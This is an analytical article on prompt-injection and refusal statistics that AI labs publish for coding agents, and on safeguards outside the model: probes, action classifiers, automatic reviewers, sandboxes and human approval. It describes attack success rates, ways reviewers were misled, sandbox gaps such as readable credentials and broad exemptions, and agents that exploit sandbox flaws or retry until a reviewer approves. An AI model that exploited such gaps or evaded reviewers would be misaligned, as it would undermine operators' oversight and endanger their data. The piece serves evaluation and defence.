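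An upper bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. In one of the September tests of prompt injection, no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself, which puts an upper bound of 0.8% on the attack success rate. But Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier had routed 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8. The 369 it let through probably looked less like attacks than the rest, so they provide little evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others.

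### From 0.56% to 90.93% in six weeks

Confidence intervals also don't account for changes in the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks. On September 1, Anthropic reported 2.68% for the same model, and 90.93% with a stronger version of Shade. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios in the July results, 27 in the September results, and all 40 with the stronger Shade.

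The rise to 2.68% probably came mostly from Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack than Opus 5 and answered 57% of the requests meant for it. This happened because Anthropic had, for the first time, left on the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model, and its rate with thinking on stayed at 0.3%. Fable 5.1's rate of 9.26% in this test almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

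The rate rose from 0.56% to 90.93% when Opus 5 faced an attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic regards the later test as a stress test rather than a picture of real attacks, but both attackers had practised on the test scenarios. The 0.56% applied only to the first attacker, and an operator who took it as a general measure of robustness would have underestimated the second attacker's success rate by a factor of about 160.

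The models' ranking also changed with the attacker. The older attacker succeeded less often against Opus 5 (2.68%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.26%), but the stronger one succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93%) than against Fable 5.1 (56.87%). Opus 4.8 again answered most of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered.

Another change corrected an error that Gray Swan found in its runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models. Those runs had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. The 0.41% that Anthropic gave in July for Opus 5 without thinking therefore doesn't show what happens with thinking off. In the test with a graphical interface, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.39% before the correction and 3.57% after it, but the fallback model makes it hard to say how much of that increase came from the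 correction.

Some differences between the published figures are noise. In the July coding test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with and without probes, filters that scan tool results for planted instructions. Attacks succeeded at least once in 8 of 40 scenarios without the probes and in 11 with them. A filter should not help the attacker, so a difference of three scenarios can evidently arise by chance.

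The refusal test in Claude Code also changed again, and it gave different results for the same models, although Anthropic describes it in the same words both times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, July | September | Permitted requests helped with, July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 83.6% | 99.82% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 90.7% | 91.55% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 90.7% | 99.64% | 99.0% |

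Sonnet 5's extra caution appeared to reduce its help with permitted requests much more in July than in September, when it refused 7.1 points more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 and helped with only 2.8 points fewer of the permitted ones. The trade-off ran in the same direction both times, but its size changed so much that one edition of the test is a poor basis for estimating how much helpfulness a model loses by being more cautious.

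### What each laboratory reports

Outsiders can examine Anthropic's figures this closely because it publishes so many of them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four companies had disclosed about prompt injection by spring 2026 and found no common standard. The Anthropic column below uses the September figures, and the other three columns rely on VentureBeat's account of the companies' documents.

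| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was doing | Coding, using other tools, operating a graphical interface, browsing | Using connectors to outside services | No published test | Tasks from a public benchmark |
| Attacks | Fixed sets and a trained attacker | Already known | None | From the benchmark |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | One overall score | None | One rate per set-up |
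| Safeguards | Results with and without prompt injection safeguards | No comparison | None | Results with and without |
| Main result | 0.07% to 56.87% of attempts succeeded without probes | Robustness score of 0.963 | "Increased resistance", without a number | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

Only Anthropic gives a prompt injection rate for coding, but the comparison doesn't cover everything the companies test. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes an evaluation of destructive actions, which matters just as much to someone who runs a coding agent.

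The numbers in the last row measure different things. OpenAI's score goes up as the model gets safer, while an attack success rate goes down. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for its previous model to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, an eighteenfold increase that is easy to miss in the scores themselves. Meta's figures show how well its filters protect an agent, but are little help in judging any particular model. Google's claim could describe a drop from 50% to 40% or from 1% to 0.8%.

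VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's high numbers count in its favour because they come from harder tests that the other companies either didn't run or didn't publish. That seems right, since a buyer who picked the company with the lowest published rate would reward the one that tested least. But Anthropic's tables for its agent tests give no confidence intervals and no results for individual cases. Some of its chat tests do have margins of error, but these may be too narrow. In a test of election-related conversations, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. The 120 conversations came from only 12 scenarios, so if the outcome depended mostly on the scenario, the margin could be as large as ±16 points.

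"With safeguards" can also refer to different safeguards. VentureBeat cites a 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards on, from Anthropic's May card. In its July card, Anthropic reported 0.08% for the same model with its strongest safeguards, while the rate without safeguards was still 31.5%. Anthropic probably tested different sets of safeguards for the two cards. VentureBeat adds that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own products, and that developers who call the model directly don't get those safeguards.

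Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark is the nearest thing to a common test. In the September edition, attackers who tried 15 attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gaps that large are unlikely to come from sampling error alone, but the comparison isn't exact. The models may have had different safeguards, and Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on the scenarios with a graphical interface, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1. Models that attackers had practised on also tend to do worse, so Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparison.

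Independent tests sometimes provide figures that a company has not published. According to VentureBeat's earlier comparison, the security company Promptfoo found that attempts to get GPT-5.2 to break its rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI's card had no equivalent figure.

All of this will become outdated quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between November 9 and 18, and the companies may have changed what they report.

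### What a report should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a refusal rate or an attack success rate.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and the share of answers that came from any fallback model |
| Harness | Its name and version, the tools available, and whether commands really ran |
| Prompt | The system prompt, or at least whether it is the one that customers get |
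| Sampling settings | Temperature, thinking and effort, confirmed from the logs |
| Cases | How many there were, who chose them and how, and whether the attacker had practised on them |
| Runs per case | The number, and what changed from one attempt to the next |
| Scoring | What counted as a failure, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong |
| Per-case results | The number of failures in each case |
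| Intervals | The method, with all runs of a case kept together, and an upper bound wherever there were no failures |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, with separate results for the model without them |

Per-case results would help most, because readers could then calculate the intervals and compare models case by case. For the Claude Code test, that means 61 numbers from 0 to 10 for each model. They would fit on half a page, and Anthropic could publish them without revealing the malicious prompts.

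## What do safeguards outside the model add?

Safeguards outside the model can stop a malicious command after the model has produced it, or limit the damage it does. Some, such as a filter on what the agent reads or a second model that reviews its commands, are also probabilistic and catch most attacks but not all. A limit enforced by the operating system applies no matter what the model writes, but only to the files and connections it covers. The protection from human approval depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the commands.

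### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic uses two kinds of filter in its agent products. Probes scan tool results for planted instructions, and an action classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with far fewer permission prompts, uses both.

In July 2026, Anthropic measured what the probes add in its coding test. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the results with thinking on.

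| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | With probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

For Opus 5, the probes reduced the number of successful attacks from about 45 to about 14 out of 8,000 attempts. The share of scenarios that a persistent attacker breached fell from a third (13 scenarios) to a tenth (four). In those four, about 1.8% of attempts succeeded, close to the rate across the original 13. The probes may therefore detect nearly every attack in some scenarios and very few in others, although 14 successes are too few to be sure.

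Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 36 times without the probes and 33 times with them, but the 33 successes were spread over more scenarios, probably by chance. A scenario where attacks work once in 200 attempts on average will count as breached in about 63% of tests. If Mythos 5 had 15 such scenarios, the number breached would differ by three or more between two identical tests about a third of the time. Anthropic attributes a similar result in its test of graphical interfaces to noise. In that test, one extra success in 2,800 attempts raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.39% to 0.43%.

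Chance is a less convincing explanation for why Mythos 5's attempt rate barely changed. The probes prevented about 70% of successful attempts on the other three models, and the same reduction would have left Mythos 5 with about 11 successes instead of 33. Chance could still explain the difference if most of the 33 came from one or two scenarios where the attacker found a working attack and kept using it. Alternatively, the probes may be worse at recognising the attacks that work on Mythos 5. Repeating the test would help to show whether the result was due to chance.

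In a different test, where agents used a web browser, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which had both filters on. Anthropic didn't publish results for the action classifier alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it.

OpenAI has published separate figures for its own reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The reviewer is a second Codex agent that approves or denies each request by the main agent to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and causing irreversible damage.

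The reviewer denied 90.3% of test cases in which the agent overstepped. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the prompt injection figure fell to 90.2%, so the reviewer must have missed at least about a tenth of the cases in those added categories. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer judged most of the missed cases not serious enough to deny, and that the researchers often agreed. That judgement may be right, but the lower figure is more relevant to someone worried about a deleted database. The dangerous cases were also partly synthetic, because OpenAI's real traffic contained too few of them.

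OpenAI warns users not to treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Its own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### When two layers multiply

An attack gets past a model and a filter only if both fail. The chance of that is

P(both fail) = P(the model fails) × P(the filter fails, given that the model has failed)

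The filter's overall miss rate is correct for the last term only if the two failures are independent.

Suppose 10,000 planted instructions target an agent protected by a filter. The model alone would follow 100 of them, and the filter misses 1,000. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 10 of the 100 instructions the model would follow, and 0.1% of all attacks succeed. Now suppose those 100 are unusually well disguised, and the filter misses 80 of them and 920 of the other 9,900. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but 0.8% of attacks succeed. Over 200 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 18% in the first case and 80% in the second.

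Anthropic's probes check incoming data, and its action classifier checks outgoing actions. This helps because an attacker who hides an instruction from the probes still needs a command that the classifier will allow. Anthropic argues that the two filters therefore fail independently, but that doesn't follow. A planted text that presents a harmful command as routine project work might fool both for the same reason. To show statistical independence, Anthropic would have to publish how often the classifier stops attacks that get past the probes, compared with how often it stops attacks in general.

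Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that attackers could mislead the automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told the magazine that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process, with only a classifier as a guardrail. He recommends separating them and placing stronger controls on the agent while it runs.

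### Limits that the operating system enforces

The best reason to combine filters with a sandbox is that text that persuades a model, and perhaps a classifier too, does not change the limits the operating system enforces. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox explains that permission decisions depend on the text of a command, sometimes with a classifier's judgement of it, while the sandbox restricts the process that the command starts.

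The difference between permission rules and sandboxing matters most when a harmful program looks ordinary. If a permission rule allows `npm test`, the harness will run it even if the project's tests contain malicious code. In a sandbox with the default settings, those tests still can't alter files outside the project and a temporary folder, or contact a server that nobody has approved.

Both companies advise users not to rely on the model alone. Exame reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents doesn't count model behaviour as a security control and recommends limiting network access to the destinations an agent needs. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic says it designs Claude models to resist planted instructions but still recommends several layers of defence. For example, if an agent follows instructions in a malicious file to send customer data to a stranger, network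 controls can block the request.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it has to ask for permission. By default, commands have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. In the cloud version, OpenAI removes any secrets after set-up, before the agent starts work.

Vendors' advice to add safeguards outside the model is sound, given how often their own tests have produced failures. But they also have an interest in giving it, because it makes customers responsible for part of the protection. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, for instance, a customer who hosts the sandbox is responsible for its network limits.

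The protection also depends on the settings. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has changed another setting. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including stored credentials, so network limits have to stop them from sending those credentials anywhere. Anthropic calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary".

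### What an allowed connection still permits

Permission to connect to a server does not limit the agent to one operation there. An agent allowed to contact a code-sharing site to download a package might also be able to upload private code to it. Anthropic warns that any set-up with outside network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the project's code.

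Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment removes part of the risk. Claude Code can give a command a meaningless placeholder instead of an access token, and a separate proxy program inserts the real token when the command contacts an approved server. This requires extra configuration and doesn't work on a Mac for tokens stored in files. The agent can also still use the token's permissions. If the token allows deleting a repository, the proxy may attach it to a request to delete one.

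The operator therefore also has to limit what each credential can do. In the Replit case, a read-only database account would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the agent followed its instructions. It would also have blocked the agent's legitimate changes, so someone would have had to make them another way.

### People who approve commands

The harness can hold each risky command until a person approves it. This should combine the flexibility of human judgement with a firm block, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

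That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A better test is to show people dangerous commands and count how many they stop. In such a test by Anthropic, reported by the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%).

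The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but they missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Many people may not be able to tell what a command will do by reading it. The testers may also have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was comparing them with a product it wanted to promote, so an independent test would be useful.

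Users seem to read plans more carefully. They reject 39% of them, according to Hyrax, though perhaps often because they dislike the design, not because they noticed a danger. Approval might be more useful if users were asked for it less often and for something they can understand.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* proposes setting boundaries in advance and letting the agent work freely inside them, instead of asking the developer repeated questions. This interrupts developers less often, but they have to configure each new capability, which is why Anthropic's post on auto mode calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to a database. A developer who needs them can exempt particular commands, which then run with the developer's full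 access.

Such exemptions can undo the protection. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff who use Codex had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule leaves the agent almost unrestricted. One configuration file pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Other users turn off all the restrictions to avoid the interruptions. People may therefore be better protected by a somewhat weaker safeguard if they would disable a strict one.

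OpenAI's automatic reviewer is meant to be such a compromise. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and manual approval would have interrupted a user for each one. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

### What a sandbox can't judge

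The other 9,280 actions in that sample stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer never checked them. A coding agent has to be able to change the project's code, so a sandbox that lets it fix a bug will also let it add a hidden security hole. A model can consider whether the new code fits what the user asked for, so its training and system prompt still matter inside the sandbox.

The model's refusals matter even more when the user is malicious, because that user chooses the sandbox settings and answers the permission prompts. OpenAI's reviewer also approves some risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. The main remaining obstacles are the model's refusals and any classifiers that the provider runs on its own servers.

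Improving the model can also achieve more than adding a filter. In Anthropic's coding test, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with probes on, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5 with no probes at all. A customer who kept the old model and added the filter would have been worse off against that attacker than one who only changed the model. (The stronger attacker that Anthropic used in September succeeded far more often against Opus 5, so the comparison may not hold for every attacker.)

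How long a sandbox contains an agent also depends on the model's behaviour. In Siren, every sandbox had a flaw, and models differed greatly in how often they exploited it. OpenAI stops a Codex session after repeated denials, partly because an agent might otherwise keep looking for a request that the reviewer will approve. An agent that accepts the first denial and tells the user what it couldn't do makes far fewer attempts that could get past a flawed sandbox.
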